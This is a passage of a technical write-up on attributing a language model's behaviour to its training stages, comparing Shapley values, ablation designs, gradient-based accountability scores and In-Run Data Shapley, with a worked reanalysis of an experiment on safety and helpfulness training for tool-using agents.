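To explain a finished model, we would use the Shapley values in the deployed order and report the checkpoint differences and leave-one-stage-out effects beside them. Both can be computed from scores the Shapley calculation already uses. If the developer can do only a few extra runs, the leave-one-stage-out effects are the best addition to the checkpoint differences, because together they show how much each stage helped or hindered the later ones.

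The table shows how many models the developer has to train and test for an exact answer, beyond the checkpoints of the deployed run. The figures for precedence constraints assume that SFT has to come first and that the other stages don't depend on each other.

| Question | Rule | Extra models, 3 stages | Extra models, 8 stages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the score change while each stage ran? | Checkpoint differences | 0 | 0 | No credit for preparing later stages |
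| What would the finished model lose without this stage? | Leave-one-stage-out effects | 2 | 7 | Effects don't add up to the total gain |
| How much of the finished model's gain is due to each stage? | Shapley value in the deployed order | 4 | 247 | Depends on how the developer runs incomplete pipelines |
| How do we divide the gain if some stages need others? | Shapley value under precedence constraints | 1 | 120 | No credit to a required stage for what it makes possible |
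| How do we divide the gain if some joining orders deserve more weight? | Asymmetric Shapley value | Up to 4 | Up to 247 | The weights can decide the ranking |
| What does a stage add when it runs next in a random order? | Nowak-Radzik value | 12 | 109,592 | Wrong total for the deployed model, and no credit for preparation |
| What does a stage add at a random position? | Sánchez-Bergantiños value | 12 | 109,592 | Wrong total for the deployed model |

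## Estimating stage contributions with ablations and without retraining

Computing exact Shapley values in the deployed order requires training 4 extra models for a three-stage pipeline, which many developers could afford, and 247 for an eight-stage pipeline, which almost none could. The alternatives are to train a well-chosen subset of the 247 or to estimate each stage's effect from records of the original training run.

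### Four retraining designs

An ablation is a training run that leaves something out to see what changes. There are four obvious designs for training stages. Their costs are easiest to compare in stage runs, where one stage run means training one stage once from one starting model:

| Design | What it estimates | Extra stage runs, 3 stages | Extra stage runs, 8 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one stage to the reference model | What each stage does alone | 2 | 7 |
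| Leave one stage out of the full pipeline | What the finished model would lose without each stage | 3 | 28 |
| Train every subset in the deployed order | Shapley values, and interactions between stages in that order | 4 | 247 |
| Train every ordered coalition | All of the above, plus order gaps and the values for ordered games | 12 | 109,592 |

These counts assume that skipping a stage means running nothing in its place, and that the developer reuses every checkpoint. Leaving out an early stage takes a lot of compute because the developer has to rerun every stage after it.

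For short pipelines, the third design requires little more training than the second. Suppose the pipeline is SFT, DPO and RLVR. To leave out SFT, the developer runs DPO on the base model and then RLVR on the result. To leave out DPO, they run RLVR on the SFT model. Those three runs produce every missing coalition except RLVR alone, which takes only one more run, so there is little reason to stop at leave-one-out.

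The gap is much wider with eight stages. The two low-compute designs measure what a stage adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to all the other stages together. Each of those terms has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley formula, so together they have two-thirds of the total weight in a three-stage pipeline but only a quarter in an eight-stage one. The remaining weight is on coalitions that neither design includes.

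### Spending a fixed budget

Retraining noise limits what any of these designs can detect. Suppose the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs that differ only in their seed. A leave-one-stage-out effect is the difference between two scores, so its standard deviation is about 7 points with one run of each pipeline and about 4 points with three runs of each. A developer who measures an effect of 6 points from single runs can't distinguish it from zero, and training other coalitions won't settle whether the effect is real.

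When the noise is this large, extra compute should go to more seeds before more coalitions. A developer with three stages and enough compute for twelve stage runs could train every ordered coalition once, or train the four missing deployed-order coalitions three times each. The second plan is better for explaining the finished model because the other orders don't enter the deployed-order Shapley value, and one seed per coalition is too few to distinguish an order gap from noise.

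The choice of seeds also depends on what the developer wants to explain. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, object that attribution by retraining measures the average contribution to a training algorithm, not the contribution to a particular model. A developer can estimate contributions to the finished model more closely by reusing its checkpoints and varying the seed only in the stages that have to run again. A developer who wants to make a claim about the recipe in general also has to run the full pipeline with new seeds.

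Long pipelines call for a different plan. The developer can draw joining orders at random, add the stages to a coalition one at a time in each order, and average what each stage adds. (The stages still train in the deployed order.) If the developer reuses earlier checkpoints, one joining order takes $n(n-1)/4$ new stage runs on average:

| Stages | Stage runs for ten sampled orders, at most (on average) | Stage runs for every subset |
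|---|---|---|
| 8 | 140 | 247 |
| 12 | 330 | 4,083 |

Sampling orders reduces computation modestly with eight stages and greatly with twelve. If a stage's measured contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging over ten sampled orders gives a standard error of about 1.6 points.

With sampled orders, a new order is worth more than a second seed on an old one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a stage's true contribution across orders, and $s$ the retraining noise of one model. With $M$ orders and $m$ independent seeds for each, the variance of the estimate is:

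$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{2s^2}{m}\right)$$

For a fixed number of runs $M \times m$, this is smallest when $m = 1$, because each new order averages out both the noise and the differences between coalitions. The formula assumes fresh runs throughout, but orders that share checkpoints also share some noise. The developer still needs a few exact repeats to measure the noise.

Another option is to train models on a sample of coalitions and fit a function that predicts the results for the rest. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) do this for groups of training data in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, using a compact representation that can include interactions among many groups. On a reasoning task with 24 groups, they trained models on 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets. Their best model's squared error on unseen subsets was 89% lower than that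 of a linear model, which gives each group a fixed contribution.

However, they designed that task to have strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model to classify news articles, the Shapley values from their best fitted model were still off by a median of 33% after 128 training runs, compared with 36% for the linear model. Fitted values like these could identify the largest contributors but couldn't reliably rank contributors with similar values.

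### Small models as stand-ins

Training smaller models makes it possible to evaluate many coalitions with less compute. The best evidence for this approach comes from *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which treated the languages in a pretraining mixture as players. The worth of a set of languages was how much it reduced the model's loss on text in a target language. Shapley values for six languages, calculated with a model of 50 million non-embedding parameters and again with one of 243 million, had a correlation of 0.999, or 0.989 without each language's effect on itself. A formula based on the smaller model's values also closely predicted the losses of models with 3.2 billion parameters.

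Post-training scores are less likely to carry over as well from small models to large ones. Loss on ordinary text improves smoothly as models grow, but a small model may fail a reasoning test completely. RLVR then has no correct answers to reinforce and looks worthless, even though it might be the most important stage at full size. Deng and colleagues found that the Shapley ranking of SFT and DPO reversed between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

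A developer who uses a small stand-in model should train at full size at least one coalition that the ranking depends on. For SFT and DPO, that is the model trained with DPO alone. If this model beats the SFT model at one size but not the other, the small model's ranking is not useful.

### The accountability score

Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They estimate a leave-one-stage-out effect from the weights, gradients and optimizer settings recorded during the original run. The method has five steps:

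1. **Define the counterfactual.** The stage's effect is the finished model's score minus that of an imagined model whose training skipped only that stage's updates. Zhang and colleagues use the log-likelihood of the correct answer as the score.
2. **Skip a single update.** If update $t$ hadn't happened, the weights would have stayed at $\theta_t$ instead of moving to $\theta_{t+1}$. The recorded weights give this first gap exactly: $w_{t+1} = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$.
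3. **Carry the gap forward.** At the next update, the real and imagined models start from slightly different weights, so they have slightly different gradients. The Hessian $H_k$ converts the gap in weights into a gap in gradients, which gives $w_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,w_k$. Repeating this to the last update gives $E_t$, the estimated effect of update $t$ on the final weights.
4. **Convert weights into a score.** The dot product of $E_t$ with the gradient of the score at the final weights estimates how much update $t$ changed the score.
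5. **Add up the stage.** The stage's accountability score is the sum over all its updates.

The full version also tracks momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without them, the third step is the same as in DVEmb, a method for individual training examples that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. For their baseline, Zhang and colleagues add up DVEmb's estimates for all the examples in a stage.

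In the one-parameter model, subtracting stage B's change of 0.5 from the final value of 0.25 gave −0.25 for running stage A alone, but the correct value is 0. The third step fixes this by carrying the gap forward through A. A halves any gap it starts with, so B's 0.5 becomes 0.25, and subtracting that from the final value gives 0.

$E_t$ doesn't depend on the test question, so a developer who saves it can apply it to a behaviour discovered after release.

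### Checks against retraining

Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with models that they retrained without each stage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they averaged the results over several kinds of stage, including one inserted example, a block of mislabelled images and stages with rotated images. The other tests had three stages each, with different data in each stage:

| Data | Model | Correlation with retraining, DVEmb | Correlation with retraining, accountability score |
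|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small fully connected network | 0.9417 (average) | 0.9456 (average) |
| CelebA, photos of faces | ResNet-18 | 0.44, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.84 |
| CivilComments, online comments | Gemma-3 with a classifier on top | 0.78, 0.96, 0.85 | 0.86, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | DenseNet-121 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.98, 0.74 |

Each correlation compares estimated and actual effects across test examples for a single stage, so it would be the same if all the estimates for that stage were a hundred times smaller. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the score finds which examples a stage affected, but weaker evidence about which of several stages mattered most.

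An error of that size is possible because the fifth step can be very inaccurate for a long stage. Suppose stage B makes ten updates, each moving the parameter halfway from its current value to 1. The stage moves the parameter from 0 to 0.999, so skipping the whole stage would lose 0.999. But skipping any one update loses only about 0.001, since the other nine make up for it, and the ten effects add up to about 0.01.

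The proof of Zhang and colleagues' error bound avoids this problem with a slightly different calculation. It first adds up the stage's updates, then carries the total change forward through only the later stages, which gives 0.999 in the example. A developer who has the checkpoints from before and after a stage can use the difference between them as the total change.

Another of their experiments does compare stages. They divided one CelebA training run into ten parts and scored each part's effect on a spurious feature, the person's gender, in a model meant to recognize blond hair. Retraining without the two highest-scoring parts lowered the log-likelihood of the spurious label by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring part raised it by 0.086. Both changes were in the predicted direction, which supports using the score to decide which parts to examine.

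The score is unnecessary for the last stage of any pipeline. Leaving out the last stage gives the checkpoint before it, so the developer only has to test a model they already have. The estimate also did worst on the last stage in the X-ray data.

None of these experiments covers a full pipeline from pretraining to alignment. The stages were all supervised training for classification, and Gemma-3's pretraining wasn't one of them. The derivation is for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while developers of language models mostly use Adam-type optimizers. The derivation also keeps the later stages' data fixed, but if a developer skipped SFT before RLVR, the recorded gradients would come from answers that the new model might never have written. Zhang and colleagues call the method's use on large models an open question.

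The method also isn't always faster than retraining. In a timing test with a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, fine-tuning on the largest dataset took 979 seconds, and calculating the scores afterwards took 1,497. Leaving out each of three equally long stages in turn takes three stage runs, about the same as one full training run. The score is a better choice than retraining when there are many stages to compare or when the questions aren't known yet.

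### Why pretraining is the hardest stage to attribute

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of their estimate. For a stage whose first update is number $t_0$ in a run of $K$ updates, the limit is:

$$|\tau - \hat\tau| \le \frac{L_\gamma D^2}{2}\, e^{2\eta\Lambda(K - t_0)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect and $\hat\tau$ is the estimate. $D$ is the total size of the stage's updates, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, and $\Lambda$ measures how quickly two nearby training runs can drift apart. $L_\gamma$ depends on the curvature of the loss and the score.

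The limit grows exponentially with the number of updates remaining, so it is much larger for early stages. If $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 with 1,000 updates remaining and about 485 million with 10,000. A small early difference can lead to a completely different model, and a straight-line approximation around the real run can't capture that change.

Pretraining is the worst case because it comes first and its updates are by far the largest in total, which matters because the limit depends on $D^2$. A huge limit doesn't prove that a particular estimate is wrong, but the theory then gives no reason to trust it. The experiments also don't show that estimates are consistently better for late stages. Accuracy was highest for the last stage on CelebA but lowest for the last stage on the X-rays.

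### A sum cannot show interaction

The accountability score does capture some of the ways in which one stage prepares another. When the calculation carries SFT's effect forward through DPO, it includes how SFT changed DPO's gradients. But the estimated effect of removing two stages together is always the sum of their separate effects:

$$\hat\tau_{\{A,B\}} = \hat\tau_A + \hat\tau_B$$

In the refusal example, SFT's effect of 60 points and DPO's of 40 both include the 30-point interaction between the two stages. Even if the method estimated both effects perfectly, it would subtract 100 points from the finished model's 80% refusal rate and predict a rate of −20% with both stages skipped, while the base model's actual rate is 10%.

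Applying the Shapley formula to these estimates wouldn't recover the interaction. When effects simply add up, each stage's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect, so the formula returns the same numbers. A two-stage pipeline is the exception, because the developer can combine the estimate with real scores. Subtracting SFT's effect of 60 from the final score of 80 gives a score of 20 for DPO alone, and the other scores come from saved checkpoints. With three or more stages, some coalitions lack several stages, and summing those stages' effects gives unreliable scores.

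The loss of information also occurs outside gradient methods. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four data groups in two pairs, where a model succeeds only if its training included at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, every group has a Shapley value of 1/4. The values of any two groups add up to 1/2, but four of the six possible combinations of two groups succeed completely and the other two fail. A developer couldn't work out which two groups are enough from any set of individual values, however exact.

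### In-Run Data Shapley

In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, applies the Shapley value inside a single training run. The players are the training examples, and each update is a separate game. The worth of a subset of the batch is how much the loss on a chosen set of test examples would fall if the update used only that subset. An update adds up the gradients of all its examples, so their order doesn't matter and the ordinary Shapley value applies. Because the Shapley value is additive, each example's values can be summed across updates.

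Calculating every subset's worth at every update would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation. For a small step, the fall in test loss is roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients. With $g_{\text{test}}$ as the gradient of the test loss and $g_i$ as the gradient from player $i$, the player's total value is:

$$\hat\varphi_i = \sum_{t} \eta_t \; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) \cdot g_i(\theta_t)$$

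A player gets a positive value when its gradient points in a direction that also lowers the test loss. On GPT-2, the approximation of a single update's effect was generally within 10%, and a version that also used the Hessian was within 4%.

Cao and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley in 2026 to avoid training a model for every set of languages. For seven languages, the exact calculation requires training 127 models, while the in-run method requires one. To check the in-run values, they trained all 127 models at the 50-million-parameter size and found a correlation of 0.939 with the exact values. Using in-run values instead of exact ones hardly affected their predictions of test loss for most languages, but the typical error rose from 1.5% to 3.6% for French and from 0.9% to 2.3% for Korean.

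That result is encouraging for data that trains together in one mixture. It doesn't carry over to stages that run one after another. When the players are stages, each update belongs to only one of them, so that stage gets all the credit for the update. Adding up the updates gives the loss before the stage minus the loss after it:

$$\sum_{t \in \text{stage } k} \bigl[\ell(\theta_t) - \ell(\theta_{t+1})\bigr] = \ell(\text{start of stage } k) - \ell(\text{end of stage } k)$$

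In-Run Data Shapley follows the order in which training happened, but it credits each update only with its immediate effect, so a stage gets no credit for preparing the model for later stages. A stage's score is the difference in performance between the checkpoints before and after it, which the developer could have measured by testing both.

The method is more useful for dividing a stage's checkpoint difference among the data sources it mixed. Wang and colleagues tried the method on the Pile, a public pretraining collection, and found that about 16% of the corpora had negative values. A GPT-2 model trained without those corpora learned faster and performed better.

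In-Run Data Shapley also requires the developer to choose the test examples before training starts, as Wang and colleagues point out in their DVEmb paper. The developer therefore can't use it on a jailbreak discovered after release unless they can replay the run.

### Contributions change during training

The estimates from all of these methods depend on when training stops. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that general text contributed a lot early in GPT-2's training, whatever the test topic, and that text closer to the topic became the larger contributor later.

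Heidari and colleagues measured the same kind of change with retrained models instead of gradients. They taught models to solve arithmetic expressions with two to five operators, and split the examples for each number of operators in half to make eight data groups. They then trained a model on each of the 256 combinations of groups, with three seeds per combination. They tested every model after every second pass over the data, so they could calculate exact Shapley values at each of those points.

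On test expressions with five operators, training examples with three and four operators contributed most of the early progress. Their contribution then levelled off or fell, and the five-operator examples became the most important. Around the time the models learned the task, the two halves of the five-operator data together contributed more than the sum of their separate effects. By the end, their effects overlapped, with an average interaction of about −0.20 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The interaction was negative for all three seeds.

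Non-additive effects accounted for as much as 66% of the variation between combinations during training, but only about 22% at the end. A linear summary would therefore have been much less accurate halfway through training than for the finished models.

The study trained on the data groups together rather than in separate stages, so it doesn't show how SFT and DPO would behave. It still gives reason for caution about shortening each stage in an ablation, which is a common way to save money. A shortened run might show that two stages reinforce each other even though the full-length stages overlap. If the budget is tight, it is safer to run fewer coalitions at full length.

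### Which decisions need a retrained model

| Decision | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|
| Which stage should we inspect first? | Checkpoint differences, with accountability scores if the records exist |
| Which data sources within a stage look harmful? | In-Run Data Shapley |
| Can the next release skip this stage? | Full-length runs without the stage, with several seeds |
| How much of the gain or blame belongs to each stage? | Every subset in the deployed order, or sampled orders for a long pipeline |
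| Would another order be better? | Full-length runs in both orders |

Estimates without retraining are good enough when a mistake would do little harm and someone will check the result. If an accountability score points to the wrong stage, the developer may only waste a few days reading that stage's data, but if the developer deletes an SFT stage because of the same score, the next model may be unusable. It is usually worth retraining one model without the suspected stage or data to avoid that.

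Some cases need a retrained model even for a rough answer. When RL follows an early stage, skipping that stage changes the text that RL trains on. Retraining is also needed when two stages may duplicate each other. Removing only one would then change little, so both would get low scores, even though removing both could be disastrous. A claim that one team or company caused a harmful behaviour also needs retrained models, because a wrong claim could have serious consequences.

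Neither approach works for pretraining at full scale. The error bound doesn't guarantee that an estimate is accurate, and a second pretraining run is usually too expensive. The developer can still use smaller models to test specific suspicions, such as whether one kind of pretraining text taught the model to refuse.

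## A worked attribution of safety and helpfulness training

A two-stage pipeline is small enough to train in every order. Plaut (2026) did this with four open-weight models in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, training each one for safety (S), for helpfulness (H), for S then H, for H then S, and for both at once. These results and the scores of the source models (the released models before this training) give a worth to every ordered coalition of the two stages, so we can calculate every attribution rule from real scores.

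### The experiment

The models act as agents on tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and another grades the agent. Most of the 144 requests are legitimate but risky if the agent is careless. For example, one user asks the agent to free up disk space without mentioning that it should keep important files.

Each attempt gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 3. An agent that refuses outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. One that completes the task recklessly scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. An agent can score 3 on both by gathering information first and then acting safely.

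To make training data, Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks and had two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, grade the attempts. He then paired attempts at the same task if their scores differed by at least 2 points. Both stages use DPO, the S stage on pairs that differ in safety and the H stage on pairs that differ in helpfulness.

The source models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had already trained all four for safety, but the models still scored poorly on it because they usually acted at the first opportunity.

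Plaut used three random seeds, each of which split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. When a model's training data came from one evaluator's scores, the other evaluator graded the model, so learning the first evaluator's quirks wouldn't help. He also used two values of $\beta$, 0.05 (which allows larger changes) and 0.1. All training updated a small set of added weights, and he tried two sizes of this set. The 480 training configurations took about 400 GPU-days. The scores below are his main results, which use the smaller set of weights.

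### How much of the first stage survives

Plaut's main measure is persistence, the share of the first stage's effect that remains after the second stage. For safety, it is:

$$\text{Persistence of S} = \frac{\text{safety}(S,H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did nothing to the earlier safety training. A value of 0 means that the model ended up as unsafe as one trained only for helpfulness. The measure for helpfulness swaps the two stages and uses the helpfulness score. These are the averages over the four models, with 95% intervals:

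| $\beta$ | Persistence of safety training | Persistence of helpfulness training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% (79% to 90%) | 11% (−1% to 20%) |
| 0.1 | 84% (76% to 94%) | 4% (−12% to 16%) |

The intervals come from resampling the test tasks, evaluators and seeds. They don't include the variation between source models, whose safety persistence ranged from 64% to 105%.

The raw scores don't show that the order of the two stages matters much, even though this table makes safety training look durable and helpfulness training look fragile.

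### The scores behind the percentages

Plaut's appendix lists the scores separately for each source model and evaluator, averaged over seeds. Averaging those eight scores for each kind of training gives:

| Training | Safety, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Safety, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
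| H | 1.48 | 1.46 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| S | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.48 | 1.69 |
| S, then H | 2.24 | 2.05 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| H, then S | 2.13 | 2.12 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.71 |

On average, helpfulness training alone didn't make the models more helpful, so later safety training had no helpfulness gain to destroy. The 11% is a share of the gap in helpfulness between the H model and the S model, and that gap exists entirely because S made the models less helpful.

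### Dividing the credit

We treat S then H as the deployed order and the source model as the reference. When one stage is missing, the other runs from the source model with its usual data and settings. Its anchor policy is the model it starts from.

At $\beta$ = 0.05, S adds 1.045 points of safety to the source model and 0.765 points to a pipeline that contains only H. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.905. The same calculation for H gives −0.011, because H adds 0.129 points to the source model but takes away 0.151 when it runs after S.

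These are the safety values under all five rules. We calculated them from unrounded averages, so some differ by 0.01 from what the rounded scores would give.

| Rule | S, $\beta$ = 0.05 | H, $\beta$ = 0.05 | S, $\beta$ = 0.1 | H, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint differences | +1.05 | −0.15 | +0.83 | −0.13 |
| Leave-one-stage-out effects | +0.77 | −0.15 | +0.59 | −0.13 |
| Shapley value in the deployed order | +0.91 | −0.01 | +0.71 | −0.01 |
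| Nowak-Radzik value | +0.85 | −0.01 | +0.74 | −0.01 |
| Sánchez-Bergantiños value | +0.88 | −0.04 | +0.73 | +0.01 |

And these are the values for helpfulness:

| Rule | S, $\beta$ = 0.05 | H, $\beta$ = 0.05 | S, $\beta$ = 0.1 | H, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint differences | −0.73 | +0.14 | −0.53 | +0.15 |
| Leave-one-stage-out effects | −0.60 | +0.14 | −0.37 | +0.15 |
| Shapley value in the deployed order | −0.67 | +0.07 | −0.45 | +0.07 |
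| Nowak-Radzik value | −0.68 | +0.07 | −0.52 | +0.07 |
| Sánchez-Bergantiños value | −0.67 | +0.06 | −0.48 | +0.04 |

Every rule attributes nearly all of the safety gain and all of the lost helpfulness to S. The choice of rule matters much less here than in the invented refusal example, because one stage had large effects and the other had small ones.

The rules differ more on H. Checkpoint differences make it look mildly harmful to safety, while its Shapley value is close to zero because it averages two opposite effects. H made the source models slightly safer and the safety-trained models slightly less safe. The sign of such a small Shapley value means very little. If the source models had scored 1.32 for safety instead of 1.35, H's value at $\beta$ = 0.05 would have been positive.

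The two ordered values again do not add up to the deployed model's gain in safety. At $\beta$ = 0.05, they total 0.84 points, but the deployed gain is 0.89. At $\beta$ = 0.1, they total 0.74, but the deployed gain is 0.70.

### Separating the order gap from the interaction

Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, describes a way of writing ordered games that is useful here. He lists rules that each add a fixed amount to a coalition's worth when a condition holds. Some conditions require only that certain players are present, and others also require them to appear in a particular order. Four rules are enough to reproduce the gains in Plaut's experiment:

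| Condition | Safety, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Safety, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is present | +1.05 | +0.83 | −0.73 | −0.53 |
| H is present | +0.13 | +0.12 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Both are present, in any order | −0.39 | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| S comes before H | +0.11 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.13 |

The third row is the interaction when H runs first, and the last row is the order gap. Their sum is the interaction when S runs first.

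For safety, the interaction is larger than the order gap and much more consistent in sign. Four source models, two evaluators, two values of $\beta$ and two orders give 32 estimates of the interaction, of which 29 are negative. The order gap changes sign with $\beta$. S then H gave the safer model in five of eight comparisons at $\beta$ = 0.05, but only one of eight at $\beta$ = 0.1.

We can get a rough interval for the order gap by treating the eight combinations of model and evaluator as independent. (They aren't quite, since each source model appears twice, so the true intervals are probably wider.)

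| Order gap (S then H, minus H then S) | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, $\beta$ = 0.05 | +0.11 | −0.06 to +0.29 |
| Safety, $\beta$ = 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.16 to +0.01 |
| Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.05 | +0.04 | −0.17 to +0.24 |
| Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.1 | +0.13 | −0.05 to +0.31 |

All four intervals include zero. The safety results therefore suggest a clear interaction with weak or no order dependence. For helpfulness, results vary so much across the eight combinations that we can't distinguish either the interaction or the order gap from zero.

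This doesn't prove that order is irrelevant, because the data at $\beta$ = 0.05 don't rule out a gap of 0.29, which would be about a third of the deployed model's safety gain. A single model can also differ from the average. For Llama at $\beta$ = 0.05, S then H scored 0.31 points higher for safety than H then S. H's Shapley value for Llama is +0.12 if S then H is the deployed order and −0.04 if H then S is.

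### Why 84% and 11% don't show an order effect

The large difference between the two persistence figures can arise even if order makes no difference. Suppose both sequences produce the same model, and helpfulness falls linearly as safety rises. If that model's safety is 84% of the way from the H model's to the S model's, safety persistence is 84%. Its helpfulness is then also 84% of the way to the S model's, so helpfulness persistence is 16%. Under these assumptions, the two figures always add up to 100%.

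The measured figures add up to 95% at $\beta$ = 0.05 and 88% at $\beta$ = 0.1. The straight line is a reasonable approximation, since Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness and found that one line explains 77% of the variation. The asymmetry is therefore about what we'd expect if both sequences ended at nearly the same place, closer to the safety-only model.

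### Comparison with the theory

The order-invariance theorem for preference training also predicts that the two sequences will match. Plaut's stages meet its conditions on the loss, the anchor policy and the preference pairs, but each stage ran for only one pass over its data, so it didn't reach the exact optimum.

The theorem allows stages to interact in their scores, so the interaction of −0.39 isn't evidence against it. For example, a safety score can't exceed 3, so two stages that both make a model more cautious can easily raise the score by less together than the sum of their separate gains.

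The theorem doesn't explain why the final models stay so close to the safety-only model. A refusal and a reckless completion of the same task can form a pair in both datasets, with opposite labels. If both stages had equally strong effects on such pairs, those effects would cancel and either sequence would end near the source model. In the experiment, S moved the models much further than H did, whichever came first.

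### Was the helpfulness training too weak?

Plaut says his helpfulness training may have been ineffective. He doubts this but hasn't ruled it out. If true, it would change the meaning of the 84%, because any first stage will look durable if the second stage does very little.

The average scores give this explanation some support. H alone left helpfulness unchanged, although the source models had room to improve. They averaged 2.22, while the best untrained model in the study scored 2.81 with one evaluator and 2.68 with the other. After S had lowered helpfulness to 1.48 at $\beta$ = 0.05, H recovered only 18% of the loss. The H datasets were nearly as large as the S datasets, so a shortage of data doesn't explain this.

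H still had some effect. When it ran after S, it raised average helpfulness and lowered average safety at both values of $\beta$, as we'd expect from working helpfulness training. H alone also affected the models differently, which the average doesn't show. At $\beta$ = 0.05, three of the four became slightly more helpful, by 0.06 to 0.13 points, while Llama became less helpful by 0.31.

Plaut suggests another possibility, that safety training may also bring the model close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Further helpfulness training would then have little effect even if the method worked well elsewhere.

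A developer could help separate these explanations by strengthening the H stage until it clearly improved the source model, then running that same stage after S. If most of the safety gain survived, the case for persistence would be much stronger. Until someone does this, H's small values describe only this H stage, and we shouldn't use them to predict what a more effective one would do.

### The source model as a baseline

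Plaut measures persistence from the model trained only on the other objective, so that persistence compares how far the second stage moved the model with how far that stage could have moved it. He does not measure from the source model because its scores reflect the original developers' decisions rather than the dynamics of his own training.

This is a sensible choice for a question about durability. It makes little difference for safety, where measuring from the source model would give 86% at $\beta$ = 0.05 and 84% at $\beta$ = 0.1. For helpfulness, measuring from the source model would make the percentage meaningless, because the denominator would be almost exactly zero.

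Plaut's baseline can have the same problem when the S and H models have similar scores. For Qwen 2.5 with the larger set of trained weights and $\beta$ = 0.1, helpfulness persistence was −132%, with an interval from −1,040% to −24%. Score differences don't have this problem, so it is safer to report them alongside any percentage.

The source model is still the right reference for attribution, because the question is how S and H changed the released model. A persistence figure can't replace the attribution because it leaves out the source model's score, so it can't show that H alone achieved nothing on average.

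### Training on both objectives at once

The joint worth of S and H could also come from the models trained on both objectives at once, instead of from either sequence. This would barely change the attribution of safety. At $\beta$ = 0.05, S would get 0.85 points and H would get −0.07. At $\beta$ = 0.1, S would get 0.67 and H would get −0.05.

However, Plaut didn't pool the two stages' data for this run. He built a separate dataset from pairs whose average of the safety and helpfulness scores differed by at least 2 points. It has 2,093 pairs with one evaluator and 3,580 with the other, while the S and H datasets together have 21,224 and 26,269. He partly made up for this by training for three passes over the data instead of one, but even counting repeats, the models were still trained on less than half as many pairs as in either sequence.

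The combined dataset also differs in content from a true pool of the S and H data, which would include the pairs on which S and H disagree most. The combined dataset leaves these pairs out because a refusal that scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness has the same average as a reckless completion that scores 0 and 3. The existing run is better treated as a third kind of training, with its own score, than as the worth of {S, H}.

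### What the report should say

A reader needs six things to interpret a stage attribution: the deployed order, the skip protocol, the reference model, the attribution rule, the number of seeds and the order gap. For Plaut's safety scores at $\beta$ = 0.05, a full statement could read:

In this example, safety training (S) comes before helpfulness training (H), and both use DPO. The reference models are the released source models, which have an average safety score of 1.35 out of 3. When we skip a stage, nothing replaces it, and the other stage keeps its data and settings and uses its starting model as the anchor policy. Shapley values in the deployed order divide a safety gain of 0.89 points into 0.91 for S and −0.01 for H, with a difference of 0.01 due to rounding. The checkpoint differences are 1.05 for S and −0.15 for H, and the leave-one-stage-out effects are 0.77 and −0.15. Each score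 is an average over four source models, two evaluators and three seeds, but we don't have scores for individual seeds, so we can't state the retraining noise. S then H scored 0.11 points higher than H then S (95% interval −0.06 to 0.29), but at $\beta$ = 0.1, S then H scored 0.07 points lower (−0.16 to 0.01). H alone didn't raise average helpfulness, so these values may not apply to more effective helpfulness training.

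The main omission is the seed scores. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* is a better example for this part of a report because it compares each difference in scores between training orders with the variation between retraining runs.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Did the developer train every model whose score enters the calculation?** If some scores are estimates, the report should say which ones and how the developer checked them.
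2. **Does each stage do its own job when it runs alone?** If it doesn't, a low value may reflect a badly tuned stage, as it might for H.
3. **What else changed when a stage moved or went missing?** In the data-valuation study, the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each stage according to a validation set, so the same stage could train for longer in one position than in another.
4. **Would another reasonable skip protocol or reference model change the ranking of the stages?** The developer should have chosen both before seeing the values.
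5. **Is the order gap small, or is the test too weak to detect a large one?** The interval should exclude any gap large enough to change the conclusion.
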